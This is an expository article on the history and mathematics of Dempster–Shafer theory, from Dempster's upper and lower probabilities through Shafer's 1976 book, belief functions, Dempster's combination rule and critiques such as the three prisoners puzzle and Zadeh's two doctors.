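# Glenn Shafer's A Mathematical Theory of Evidence (1976) and the origin of Dempster–Shafer theory

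## From Dempster's upper and lower probabilities to Shafer's book

*A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976) is a book by the American statistician Glenn Shafer about degrees of belief, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that express how strongly evidence supports a claim. Most theorists who use such numbers require them to obey the rules of probability. Shafer proposed a looser set of rules, which he adapted from papers that Arthur Dempster, a statistician at Harvard, had written in the 1960s. Researchers now call the result Dempster–Shafer theory, or the theory of belief functions, and most of its users are outside statistics, in engineering and artificial intelligence.

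### Chance, belief and the prior

"Probability" can mean chance, the frequency with which a repeatable process such as the roll of a die gives a certain outcome. It can also mean degree of belief, as when a detective thinks a burglary was probably an inside job. The burglary happened only once, so the detective has to judge from the evidence rather than from a frequency. In 1837 the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson proposed calling the first idea "chance" and keeping "probability" for the second, but the usage never caught on.

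Mathematicians usually apply the same axioms to chances and degrees of belief. One of these axioms is additivity: when A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is P(A) + P(B). P(A) and P(not A) therefore sum to 1, so any confidence a person withholds from A goes to its opposite. Additivity is hard to dispute for chances, since the share of die rolls that show a one or a two is the share of ones plus the share of twos. Shafer made that point in a 1978 article, which Yager and Liu (2007) reprint in *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions*, but he denied that degrees of belief must add up in the same way. He knew that other scholars had argued for additive belief, but he suspected that the success of Bayesian statistics had done more than their arguments to win acceptance for the idea.

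Bayesian theory is the view that degrees of belief are additive probabilities, which a person revises by conditioning on new evidence. It takes its name from Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman whose essay on the subject came out in 1764, after his death. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the degree of belief in H before the evidence arrives. Suppose a medical test comes back positive for 90 per cent of people who have a disease and for 10 per cent of people who don't. If the prior probability of disease is 0.01, a positive result raises it to about 0.08. If the prior is 0.3, the same result raises it to about 0.79. The updated probability therefore depends heavily on the prior, and the rule doesn't specify how to choose it.

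### Fisher's argument without a prior

In 1930 the British statistician R. A. Fisher introduced what he called the fiducial argument, which he thought could sometimes give a probability distribution for an unknown quantity without a prior. Suppose an instrument gives a reading x when the true quantity is θ, and its error, a = x − θ, follows a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1. Before anyone takes a reading, the probability that a lies between −1.96 and 1.96 is 95 per cent. If the reading is then 10, Fisher would still give the error a 95 per cent probability of lying in that range. Since θ = 10 − a, he would conclude that θ lies between 8.04 and 11.96 with the same probability.

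The doubtful step is the "going on believing", because a Bayesian with a prior opinion about θ would normally revise her view of the error too once she saw the reading. A reading far above what she expected, for example, suggests a large positive error. Statisticians also found that the argument could give more than one answer to the same problem, and that it sometimes conflicted with Jerzy Neyman's confidence intervals, a rival method that most of them preferred. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, a memoir of the book, Shafer (2016) recalls that the Princeton statistician John Tukey devoted a series of lectures in 1958 to putting Fisher's examples in order, and concluded, "I see no justified general conclusions."

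Dempster, who had studied at Princeton, was more sympathetic, but he was bothered by a gap that Fisher had admitted. As Dempster (2010) recounts in *Statistical Inference from a Dempster-Shafer Perspective*, the fiducial argument could not handle discrete data, not even a sequence of yes-or-no observations, which Jacob Bernoulli and Bayes had both treated in the eighteenth century. Dempster began to work on that case around 1960.

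His solution, published in 1966, can be shown with an example in which an unknown share p of a population smokes. The population is represented by points spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with the smokers between 0 and p. One person is drawn at random and turns out to smoke. Her position, a, is unknown, but p must be at least a. In Fisher's instrument example, each possible error fixed one value of θ, whereas here each possible position allows any value of p from a to 1.

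The second person drawn is at position b. Half the time b falls below a, and then she certainly smokes. Otherwise she may or may not smoke, depending on p. So the probability that she smokes is at least 1/2 and at most 1. For a sample of n people of whom T smoke, Dempster derived the bounds T/(n + 1) and (T + 1)/(n + 1) on the probability that the next person smokes. With seven smokers out of ten, the bounds are 0.64 and 0.73. (A Bayesian who starts by treating every value of p as equally likely gets 0.67, between the two.) The method leaves a gap between the bounds because it uses no prior, and the gap shrinks as the sample grows.

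### One-to-many mappings

Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, stripped the idea of its statistical setting. He started from two spaces. The first, X, carries an ordinary probability measure μ. The second, S, contains the possibilities that someone actually cares about. A mapping Γ links them by matching each x in X with a set Γx of possibilities in S, namely those compatible with x. For any subset T of S, the upper and lower probabilities are

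Upper(T) = μ{x : Γx ∩ T ≠ ∅} / μ{x : Γx ≠ ∅}

Lower(T) = μ{x : Γx ≠ ∅ and Γx ⊆ T} / μ{x : Γx ≠ ∅}.

The upper probability of T includes every x that could lead to an outcome in T, and the lower probability includes only those that must. Dempster discarded any x that is compatible with nothing in S, and the denominator rescales the rest. When Γx always has exactly one member, the upper and lower probabilities both equal the ordinary probability. The lower probability of T and the upper probability of its complement always sum to 1.

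Suppose a witness reports that A happened, and we judge her reliable with probability 0.8. If she is reliable, A is true, and if she isn't, A may be true or false. X then has two members, "reliable" with probability 0.8 and "unreliable" with probability 0.2. The mapping sends "reliable" to {A} and "unreliable" to {A, not-A}. Only "reliable" guarantees A, so the lower probability of A is 0.8. Both members are compatible with A, so its upper probability is 1. Neither member guarantees not-A, so the lower probability of not-A is 0. Only "unreliable" is compatible with not-A, so its upper probability is 0.2. The 0.2 doubt about the witness therefore doesn't count as belief that A is false. A Bayesian would also need a prior for A and an estimate of how often an unreliable witness happens to be right.

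Suppes and Zanotti (1977), in *On Using Random Relations to Generate Upper and Lower Probabilities*, give an example in which the uncertainty comes from observation. Someone tosses two fair coins, one new and one so worn that an observer may misread it, and the observer counts the heads. If the new coin lands heads, the count will be 1 or 2; if it lands tails, the count will be 0 or 1. A count of at least 1 therefore has lower probability 0.5 and upper probability 1, while a count of exactly 1 has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1. They remark that a strict Bayesian would eliminate the difference between the upper and lower probabilities by assigning a probability to the misreading, but they think it is often more natural to keep the difference.

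### From lower probabilities to degrees of belief

Shafer came to statistics more or less by accident. When he arrived at Berkeley in July 1969 to study mathematics, the mathematics advisers were on holiday, but the graduate adviser in statistics had his door open. The frequency-based methods taught at Berkeley puzzled Shafer, and he was not convinced by the Bayesians' claim that rational people must have beliefs that obey the probability calculus. He moved to Harvard, where he took Dempster's course on statistical inference in the spring of 1971. Dempster mentioned upper and lower probabilities only briefly, but Shafer spent the summer studying his papers on them, which others had told him were deep and hard to understand. That autumn he returned to Princeton, where he had been an undergraduate, and Geoffrey Watson of the statistics department suggested that he give a talk on the subject.

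By then Shafer's interest had moved from Dempster's statistical methods to the calculus they used. Dempster had a rule for combining upper and lower probabilities from independent sources, and Shafer saw no reason to confine it to statistical samples. In his doctoral dissertation, submitted at Princeton in May 1973, he renamed the lower probabilities "degrees of belief". He pictured belief as a quantity that a person divides among hypotheses, assigning some to single hypotheses and some only to groups of them, and he wrote down axioms for the resulting "belief functions". Gil Hunt, a probabilist on the committee, certified that the mathematics was sound and was probably the only person who read it at the time. A couple of years later, Shafer discovered that the French mathematician André Revuz had long before published the theorem Shafer was proudest of.

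The renaming involved a change of view. Shafer treats the witness's 0.8 as the amount of belief in A that the testimony justifies. In the preface to the book, he says that he abandons the idea that 0.8 and 1 are bounds on an unknown true probability of A. That idea had some mathematical support, because Dempster had proved in 1967 that his pairs are the exact minimum and maximum over a certain class of ordinary probabilities. But Dempster (2007), in *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians*, regretted that his own terms had encouraged this reading, since "true probabilities nowhere appear in the theory".

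Shafer also found earlier versions of the idea. Through a seminar on the history of probability that he attended in the autumn of 1972, he learned of a translation of the last part of Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* (1713). Bernoulli is famous for the law of large numbers in that work, but he also discussed how to weigh arguments. In a 1977 review of Shafer's book, *A mathematical theory of evidence, by Glenn Shafer*, the engineer and probability theorist Terrence Fine noted that Bernoulli was willing to give a claim and its opposite probabilities that do not sum to 1. Johann Heinrich Lambert went further in 1764 and stated a special case of Dempster's combination rule.

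Two rules for testimony are older still. They appeared in a 1699 article whose author historians later identified as the English bishop George Hooper. The first rule applies when witnesses independently report the same event. If two witnesses are reliable with probabilities p1 and p2, both are unreliable with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2), so the degree of belief in the event should be 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2). With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, that is 0.92. The second rule applies to hearsay, where one witness reports what another said. The report is reliable only if both witnesses are, so the degree of belief is p1 × p2, or 0.48 with the same probabilities.

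### The conjecture that became a book

Shafer joined the Princeton faculty in 1973 with light teaching duties. He now suspected that a body of evidence could be broken down into items as simple as the testimony of one of Hooper's witnesses. Each item would give some degree of belief to a single proposition and leave the rest uncommitted. He called such an item a simple support function and assigned it a weight of evidence, −log(1 − p), where p is the degree of belief it gives. The logarithm turns Hooper's multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, the witnesses with reliabilities 0.8 and 0.6 have weights of 1.61 and 0.92, and the total of 2.53 corresponds to the combined belief of 0.92.

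A frame of discernment, in Shafer's terms, is a set of mutually exclusive possibilities, exactly one of which is true. Anyone can refine a frame by splitting its members. For example, a detective who began with "insider" and "outsider" may decide to distinguish tall burglars from short ones as well. Shafer wanted to know how refining a frame affects the weights.

A small case shows why they can change. One witness, reliable with probability 0.5, reports a tall insider. A second, independent and equally reliable, reports a short insider. They cannot both be reliable, so three cases remain: only the first is reliable, only the second is, or neither is. Each case had an original probability of 0.25 and has 1/3 after rescaling. Two of the three imply an insider, so "insider" gets a degree of belief of 2/3. On the coarse frame, which ignores height, this is a weight of 1.10 against an outsider.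 On the finer frame, the two testimonies have weights of 0.69 each, or 1.39 in total. The weight is lower on the coarse frame because that frame leaves out the disagreement about height.

Shafer conjectured that whenever the belief functions on both frames come from combining simple items of this kind, the total weight against a possibility is at least as great on the finer frame as on the coarser one. He had no proof, but he thought the matter very important and set out to write an article explaining it. Readers would first need the axioms for belief functions, then Dempster's rule, conditioning, the relation to Bayesian theory and the notion of refinement. He recalls that the article "got longer and longer" until it was a book.

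Nevin Zhang later proved the conjecture's main point, but few people noticed. Readers preferred the introductory chapters. Shafer was still dismayed in the 1990s at how hard it was to interest anyone in weights of evidence, as he wrote in his *Foreword* to a collection of papers on the theory.

### Contents and publication

Shafer's book, which has a foreword by Dempster, opens with a critique of Bayesian theory and then sets out belief functions and Dempster's rule. The middle chapters cover simple support functions, weights of evidence and the relations between coarser and finer frames. Because the conjecture concerned only finite frames, Shafer left out the more advanced mathematics of his dissertation, and the proofs in the appendices seldom require more than the binomial theorem. He also replaced Dempster's methods of statistical inference with a simpler one, which converts the likelihoods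 of a set of hypotheses (how probable each makes the observed data) directly into degrees of belief. The book closes by discussing the limits of numerical degrees of belief.

Wiley, whose statistics series had old ties to Princeton, was eager to publish the book. Shafer thought the likely price of around $20 was too high, and he felt that work done on a government grant belonged with a non-profit press. So he went to Princeton University Press and insisted on a contract without royalties. The book came out in 1976 at 297 pages, for $17.50 in cloth and $8.95 in paperback. By then Shafer had left Princeton for the mathematics department at the University of Kansas, in his home state.

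## Belief functions and the representation of ignorance

Suppose a detective knows that one of three people, Ann, Bob or Carol, committed a burglary. Her frame of discernment, Θ, is the set {Ann, Bob, Carol}, and each proposition about the culprit corresponds to a subset of it. For example, "It was Ann or Bob" corresponds to {Ann, Bob}.

The basic probability assignment, m, gives the amount of belief that she commits to exactly each subset and to nothing more specific. The amounts sum to 1, and the empty set gets none, because one of the three must be guilty. Suppose she sets m(Ann) = 0.3, m(Ann or Bob) = 0.4 and m(anyone) = 0.3. The 0.4 might rest on signs that the burglar had a key, if only Ann and Bob had one. The last 0.3 stays with the whole frame, because her evidence doesn't justify committing it to a smaller subset.

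The belief function Bel and the plausibility Pl are totals of these amounts:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every B contained in A

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A) = the sum of m(B) over every B that overlaps A.

| Culprit | m | Bel | Pl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Carol | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Ann or Bob | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Ann or Carol | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Bob or Carol | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
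| Anyone | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

None of the evidence points to Bob in particular, so Bel(Bob) = 0. But only the 0.3 on Ann counts against him, so Pl(Bob) = 0.7.

In place of additivity, belief functions satisfy an inequality. When A and B cannot both be true, Bel(A or B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B). The left side can be larger because it includes belief that the detective commits to "A or B" without choosing between them. Here Bel(Ann or Bob) is 0.7, while the separate beliefs add up to only 0.3. If A and B overlap, the rule becomes

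Bel(A or B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A and B),

and similar inequalities hold for three or more sets. It follows that Bel(A) + Bel(not A) can be less than 1. Shafer took these inequalities as his axioms. On a finite frame they are equivalent to the definition through m, which anyone can recover from Bel by subtraction: m(Ann or Bob) = 0.7 − 0.3 − 0 = 0.4. Martin (2022), in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, points out that Shafer deliberately offered no justification for the axioms and never claimed that it would be irrational to reject them.

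Ordinary probabilities are the special case in which m is positive only for single possibilities. Bel and Pl are then equal, and the inequality becomes an equation. At the other extreme, Shafer represented having no evidence at all with the vacuous belief function, which assigns m = 1 to the whole frame. It gives every other proposition a belief of 0, and every proposition except the impossible one a plausibility of 1.

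### Lack of belief and disbelief

Shafer complained in the book that Bayesian theory "cannot distinguish between lack of belief and disbelief". If a court throws out Carol's alibi, it has less reason to believe her innocent but no new evidence of her guilt. Lowering the probability that she is innocent would raise the probability that she is guilty, but Bel(Carol's innocence) can fall while Bel(Carol's guilt) stays at 0.

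A Bayesian who has no evidence might give every possibility the same probability, a rule associated with the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Shafer objected with an example about the star Sirius, which Fabio Cuzzolin restates in *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018). If the possibilities are life near Sirius and no life, the rule gives life a probability of 1/2. If "no life" is then split into planets without life and no planets, the probability of life falls to 1/3, even though the evidence hasn't changed. The vacuous belief function gives life a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 with either set of possibilities.

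In *The limited expressiveness of single probability measures*, Dubois instead raises the probability of extraterrestrial life to 2/3 by dividing life into two cases, animal life and plants only. The same problem arises with continuous quantities. Suppose a 60-kilometre journey takes between one and two hours. If all times in that range are equally likely, the chance of arriving within an hour and a half is 1/2. If all speeds between 30 and 60 kilometres an hour are equally likely, the chance is 2/3.

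Subjective Bayesians can fairly reply that their theory does not require equal priors. Someone who gives life a probability of 1/2 can keep it there and divide the other half between the two lifeless cases. The Sirius example therefore refutes Laplace's rule but not Bayesian theory. It is still unclear where the 1/2 came from, since a second person with no evidence could just as well have started at 0.1.

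Equal probabilities have another defect, which Teddy Seidenfeld also noted in *Statistical evidence and belief functions*. They give heads the same probability whether someone knows nothing about a coin or knows that it is fair. Bayesians can answer that the two states differ in how much new evidence changes the probability. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still gives heads a probability of 1/2 after ten heads in a row. Someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely also starts at 1/2, but gives heads a probability of 11/12 after ten heads. This answer distinguishes the two states, but it requires a prior over the possible biases, which Bayesians must again choose without evidence.

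The more radical reply replaces the single prior with a set of priors. A person who knows nothing about Sirius rules out no distribution, so her probabilities for life there range from 0 to 1. Isaac Levi took this approach in *Dissonance and consistency according to Shackle and Shafer*. Smith (2022) argues for belief functions in *Respecting evidence*, but says that many philosophers have adopted sets of probabilities over the past half-century because they want degrees of belief to respect the evidence. Sets of probabilities and belief functions give identical numbers for complete ignorance and differ only when evidence comes in.

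### The coherence argument

Bayesians also argue that degrees of belief must be additive, whatever the evidence. In the version the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti put forward in the 1930s, a person names a price for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. That price is her degree of belief in A, and she must buy or sell at it, whichever her opponent chooses. Suppose the detective uses her Bel values as prices. She prices a ticket on Bob's guilt at $0 and a ticket on his innocence at $0.30. Her opponent buys both for $0.30, and since one of them must pay $1, she is certain to lose $0.70. If her prices had added to more than $1, the opponent would have sold her both tickets instead. She can avoid a certain loss only if her prices sum to exactly $1, and Bayesians call such prices coherent.

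The argument works only if she must buy and sell at the same price. If she may buy at Bel and sell at Pl, she will pay up to $0.30 for the ticket on Bob's innocence but won't sell it for less than $1. Her opponent then cannot guarantee himself a profit. Shafer accepted that badly chosen buying and selling prices can still lead to a sure loss, but prices set by belief functions never do.

Many people seem to behave as if they had two prices. Dubois describes Daniel Ellsberg's urn, in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are black or white in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on white, but on "black or white" than on "red or black". No single probability distribution fits both choices, because the first implies that white has a probability below 1/3 and the second implies the same for black, yet the two must add up to 2/3. A belief function with m(red)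 = 1/3 and m(black or white) = 2/3 fits both, if people prefer the bet with the higher Bel. The urn is better evidence about how people bet than about how they should, since a Bayesian can call the choices a mistake.

Shafer thought the immediate purpose of a probability judgment is to understand something. Though few would deny that accepting a sure loss is irrational, he doubted that avoiding one in a particular betting scheme should govern how people assess evidence. Howard Raiffa, a leading decision theorist at Harvard, had no such doubt. He recognized that real decision makers could fall short of the Bayesian ideal, but he accepted no other. His collaborator John Pratt wrote more bluntly in 1986 that for anyone whose decisions conflict with Bayesian expected utility, trying to "find other rationalities is a waste of time". Shafer recalls that the psychologist Amos Tversky agreed with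 him that this went too far, but admitted that when he talked with Raiffa, he agreed with Raiffa too.

Shafer's main answer, in *Two Theories of Probability* (1981), was that people often don't think of a piece of evidence until they have found it. De Finetti's argument requires a person to price every gamble on a frame, or list of possibilities, that she has before the evidence arrives. To justify conditioning, he added a bet on A that is called off if E turns out false. He took the price of that bet as the probability of A given E, and assumed that the person would keep the same price for A after learning E. But Shafer had seen some odd pieces of timber in his attic before it occurred to him that they might be evidence of which part of the house was older, so he could hardly have priced a bet that depended on them beforehand.

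Bayesians told Shafer to imagine someone who had foreseen the evidence and ask what she would have believed. He replied that he couldn't say how probable the evidence had been, because every detail counted as part of it makes it less probable, and he had no record of which details had influenced him. He granted that the problem largely disappears when a Bayesian only compares how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses. But someone who makes that comparison after seeing the evidence isn't conditioning a distribution she held beforehand, so Bayes's rule has to be justified by how well it works in practice, as Shafer's own rules do.

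Shafer's 1992 reply to critics, *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, added that conditioning strictly requires a protocol that specifies what one might learn and under what conditions. Everyday evidence rarely comes with one, and Bayesians usually decide afterwards which of their evidence to treat as "prior". His objection is strongest against the claim that coherence obliges everyone to assess new evidence by conditioning. It is weaker against additivity itself, because the detective could still price every bet on her three suspects today.

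### Lower bounds or coded messages

In a 1978 review of the book in *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, Peter Williams asked what degrees of belief mean if they are not prices or probabilities. He wanted to read Bel(A) as the highest price a cautious person would pay for a ticket on A. This is roughly the same as reading it as a lower bound on an unknown probability, the idea Shafer had abandoned in his preface. On that reading, the detective knows only that the probability of Ann is at least 0.3 and that of "Ann or Bob" at least 0.7.

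In *Constructive Probability* (1981), Shafer proposed a different meaning. On his account, people construct numerical beliefs by comparing their evidence with a scale of standard examples, rather than finding the numbers ready-made in their heads. A Bayesian compares the evidence with games in which chance decides what is true. A probability of 0.3 that Ann is the culprit then means that the evidence is about as strong as knowing that the culprit was chosen by a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of picking Ann.

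Shafer illustrated belief functions with examples in which chance decides what a message means. Suppose someone who knows something about which of three suspects is guilty picks a code at random from a list, encodes a true message and sends it to a detective. The detective knows the list and the chance of each code, but not which code was used, so she tries them all. Under the first code, which has chance 0.3, the message reads "Ann". Under the second, with chance 0.4, it reads "Ann or Bob". Under the third, with chance 0.3, it reads "one of the three", which she already knew. Bel(A) is the total chance of the codes under which the message implies A. She keeps these chances after seeing the message, much as Fisher kept his probabilities for an instrument's error after a reading.

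Suppose that Bob produces a perfect alibi. "Ann or Bob" then means Ann, so the first two codes both point to her and her degree of belief rises to 0.7. On the lower-bound reading it rises only to 0.5, because the 0.4 might have belonged entirely to Bob. Ruling him out would then leave Ann and Carol with equal shares of 0.3. Both readings start from the same numbers, so a person has to decide which comparison fits her evidence before she can use them.

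Williams saw this as a defect. Before the alibi, the detective should pay at most $0.50 for a ticket on Ann that is called off if Bob is guilty. After it, she would pay $0.70 for what has become the same bet. Williams concluded that Shafer's degrees of belief could not be betting rates. Shafer replied that they could, because a price set before the alibi need not hold after it. De Finetti had assumed that it would. That assumption is natural for people who think of the truth as the outcome of a lottery, but betting in general does not require it.

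In Shafer's example, the police trace a burglar to a rooming house and believe to degree 0.95 that he lives there. They then learn that the burglar has blood type O. Under the coded-message reading, they believe to degree 0.95 that he is a roomer with type O. Under the lower-bound reading, the support for his being a roomer drops to 0, because the bound allows distributions in which a burglar from the house never has type O. Restoring the 0.95 requires assuming that blood type is independent of where the burglar lives. Shafer took this as a sign that sets of probabilities still depend on something like priors.

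A variation is less favourable to Shafer. If there are 20 roomers and 19 have alibis, the belief function transfers the full 0.95 to the one without an alibi. A set of probabilities that treats the roomers as equally likely culprits gives that roomer only about 0.49. A Bayesian could well prefer the lower figure, since each alibi makes it more likely that the trail to the house was false.

Williams also showed that sets of probabilities can express opinions that belief functions cannot. Suppose the evidence supports heads to degree 1/2 on each of two coin tosses but does not show how the tosses are related. Across all the distributions that fit, the lowest probability of two heads is 0 and the lowest probability of at least one head is 1/2. No belief function can assign both values, because the inequality for overlapping sets would require 1/2 ≥ 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 = 1. Shafer answered that Williams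 should have started from evidence rather than numbers, and that someone with real evidence could judge the support for two heads directly.

Shafer admitted that the coded messages explain the rules only in the theory's own terms and don't rule out a better theory. In *Weighing Evidence*, he and Tversky so treat Bayesian theory and belief functions as two languages, each with its own scale. This proposal did not end disagreement about interpretation, even among people who use belief functions. Smets (2000) lists five interpretations, including lower probabilities, and blames most of the errors in the literature on calling them all Dempster–Shafer theory.

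### What the book leaves open about decisions

The book is about judging evidence and doesn't explain how to act on the result. Suppose someone offers to sell the detective a $0.50 ticket that pays $1 if Bob is innocent. Her belief in his innocence is 0.3 and its plausibility is 1, but these numbers alone aren't enough to decide whether she should buy it.

One cautious way to price such a gamble, found in Shafer's 1981 article, is to multiply each amount m(B) by the worst payoff within B and add the results. Only the 0.3 on Ann guarantees a payment, so the ticket is worth $0.30 and the detective declines. Philippe Smets, a Belgian researcher who had applied belief functions to medical diagnosis, instead divided each m(B) equally among the members of B. This gives Ann 0.6, Bob 0.3 and Carol 0.1. The ticket is then worth $0.70, and the detective buys it.

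Equal division brings back the Sirius problem, because the vacuous belief function yields a betting probability for life of 1/2 on one frame and 1/3 on the other. Smets's defence was to separate belief from betting, so that people revise their beliefs first and work out betting probabilities only when they have to choose. An example from Dubois shows why the order matters. A coin toss decided whether a killer would be a man or a woman, and the suspects are Peter, Paul and Mary. Half the belief therefore goes to "Peter or Paul" and half to Mary. If Peter turns out to have an alibi, the half assigned to "Peter or Paul" passes to Paul, so he and Mary each have 1/2. Dividing that half equally between the men before conditioning on the alibi would instead give Paul 1/3 and Mary 2/3.

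Shafer wrote his own account of decision-making in 1982, but it was not published until 2016. He argued that people's goals, like their beliefs, are specific only up to a point, so people can score an action by the goals it serves without tracing its consequences in ever finer detail.

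## Dempster's rule for combining evidence

Each belief function so far has represented a single body of evidence. Dempster's rule takes two of them on the same frame and produces a third, which represents both bodies of evidence together. If m1 and m2 are the two basic probability assignments, the rule has four steps:

1. Multiply m1(B) by m2(C) for every pair of sets B and C.
2. Assign each product to the intersection of B and C, the possibilities that both sets allow.
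3. Discard the products of pairs that have no possibility in common. Their total, K, is the conflict.
4. Divide what remains by 1 − K, so that the amounts again sum to 1.

In symbols, for any non-empty set A,

m(A) = [the sum of m1(B) × m2(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = A] / (1 − K).

Suppose one witness, reliable with probability 0.8, reports that A happened, and another, reliable with probability 0.6, reports that it didn't. Each commits some belief to one side and leaves the rest uncommitted, so there are four products:

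| | Second witness: not-A (0.6) | Second witness: uncommitted (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| First witness: A (0.8) | conflict, 0.48 | A, 0.32 |
| First witness: uncommitted (0.2) | not-A, 0.12 | uncommitted, 0.08 |

The conflict is 0.48, which leaves 0.52. Dividing by 0.52 gives 0.62 for A, 0.23 for not-A and 0.15 uncommitted. Each witness's report has weakened the other's, and the less reliable witness's report has lost more support. If both had reported A, there would have been no conflict, and the rule would have given Hooper's 0.92.

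Several belief functions can be combined in any order with the same result, and combining a belief function with the vacuous one leaves it unchanged. If the conflict is total (K = 1), the rule is undefined because it would require division by zero.

Shafer justified the steps of Dempster's rule with his example of coded messages. Two people who know the truth each send a message in a code drawn at random. The codes are drawn independently, so the receiver multiplies their probabilities. Both messages are true, so the truth lies in their intersection. If a pair of codes would make the messages contradict each other, the senders can't have used it, so the receiver rules it out and scales up the probabilities of the remaining pairs proportionally. The senders must choose what to say without knowing the codes. Otherwise a sender could pick a message that decodes to something false under most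 of the codes, and the rescaling would mislead the receiver.

### Conditioning and the three prisoners

Conditioning is the special case in which the second belief function commits all belief to one set E, as Bob's alibi does to {Ann, Carol}. If the first belief function is an ordinary probability P, the conflict is 1 − P(E), and the rule gives any set A the belief P(A and E) / P(E), which is Bayesian conditioning.

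Dempster's rule also covers some uncertain evidence. *Some Alternatives to Bayes' Rule* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1983) describes a listener who hears a recording of Shakespeare and thinks the voice is probably Laurence Olivier's, but possibly John Gielgud's. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had proposed a rule for such cases that changes the probabilities of the two actors but leaves all probabilities conditional on either actor unchanged. Shafer showed that Dempster's rule gives the same result when it combines the listener's earlier probabilities with a belief function that divides belief between the two actors.

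Diaconis and Zabell were less satisfied with how the rule handles an old puzzle. A prison has randomly chosen one of three men, Art, Ben and Carl, to free, and will execute the other two. Art asks the guard to name one of the others who will die. The guard, who never lies, says "Ben". The puzzle is whether Art should now think his chance of release has risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

The frame has to include what the guard says, so it has four members:

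- Art goes free and the guard says "Ben".
- Art goes free and the guard says "Carl".
- Ben goes free and the guard says "Carl".
- Carl goes free and the guard says "Ben".

The random choice commits 1/3 to the first two cases jointly, because Art doesn't know which name the guard would give if Art were to be released. It commits 1/3 to each of the other two. When the guard says "Ben", the second and third cases are ruled out. The first case then gets the whole 1/3 that it shared with the second, and the fourth keeps its 1/3. After rescaling, Art's belief in his release and its plausibility are both 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/2 if the guard says "Carl".

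A Bayesian would need to know p, the probability that the guard says "Ben" when Art is going free. Bayes's rule then gives Art a probability of p/(1 + p) of going free. If the guard picks a name at random, p is 1/2 and Art's chance is still 1/3. Depending on the guard's habits, Art's chance can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's answer of 1/2 is correct if the guard always says "Ben" when he can. If the guard says "Carl" instead, 1/2 is correct only if he always says "Carl" when he can. No guard can have both habits, so 1/2 can't be correct for both answers from the same guard.

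Art is therefore certain to lose money if he uses his degrees of belief as prices. He will sell a $1 ticket on his own release for 33 cents before he talks to the guard and buy it back for 50 cents afterwards, whatever the guard says. Belief functions protect him from a sure loss on bets made at one time, but not on this sequence. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, attribute such results to assumptions that are each plausible but cannot all hold together. The Bayesian bounds are also odd, because Art starts with a probability of exactly 1/3 and either answer leaves him knowing only that it lies between 0 and 1/2. Statisticians call this widening dilation.

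Diaconis and Zabell thought the 1/2 would disturb a Bayesian. They argued that Dempster's rule either contains hidden assumptions that pick out one number from the range or does something quite different from ordinary conditioning and needs its own explanation. They also showed that Art's probability is 0 under a rule that looks equally reasonable but divides lower probabilities where Dempster's divides upper ones. They asked in what sense either rule was right. Their comparison with bounds is strongest as an objection if degrees of belief are lower bounds on probabilities, an interpretation Shafer rejected. But the prediction that any answer will raise Art's hopes looks wrong however degrees of belief are interpreted.

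Shafer agreed that Art should not move to 1/2, but replied that the puzzle was originally about ordinary probability, where a Bayesian who conditions only on "Ben will die" also gets 1/2. The remedy is to model how the news arrives. Art should condition on the guard's statement, which requires a view about how the guard chooses between the names. Without one, he has no good Bayesian argument either.

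Shafer also denied that the puzzle met the conditions for Dempster's rule. The guard never says that Art will die, so the news is biased, and the rule requires that the two items of evidence interact without systematic bias. Adding the guard's words to the frame does not remove the bias. This reply defends the rule against the charge that it gives a wrong answer, but it makes users responsible for noticing when the rule doesn't apply.

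### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, the Berkeley computer scientist who introduced fuzzy sets, objected to the rescaling step. In his best-known example, two doctors examine a patient. The first assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. They agree only on the tumour, which gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the other 0.9999 is conflict. Rescaling divides 0.0001 by itself, which gives 1, so the rule makes the tumour certain although both doctors thought it very unlikely. The result would be the same if each had given the tumour one chance in a million.

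*A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (Cohen 2013) includes Shafer's reply and retells the example with two analysts identifying an object, one from photographs and the other from human intelligence sources. Shafer argued that if both experts are perfectly reliable, the rule's answer is correct. In the original example, the first doctor rules out concussion by giving it 0, and the second rules out meningitis in the same way, so only the tumour is left. But experts are seldom perfectly reliable, and Shafer's book allows for this with a method called discounting. To discount a doctor by 10 per cent, we multiply each of the doctor's amounts by 0.9 and commit the remaining 0.1 to the whole frame. If we discount both doctors this way, the rule gives meningitis and concussion 0.47 each and the tumour 0.01, and leaves 0.05 uncommitted.

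Bayes's theorem gives the same answer as Dempster's rule when given the same zeros. Suppose the three diseases are equally likely beforehand, and treat each doctor's numbers as the probabilities of that doctor's findings under each disease. Meningitis then gets 0.99 × 0 and concussion 0 × 0.99, so the tumour is again certain. If each doctor had assigned 0.001 to the other's diagnosis and lowered the 0.99 to 0.989, the tumour would get about 0.05 under both theories. The problem in the example therefore comes more from the zeros than from Dempster's rule in particular.

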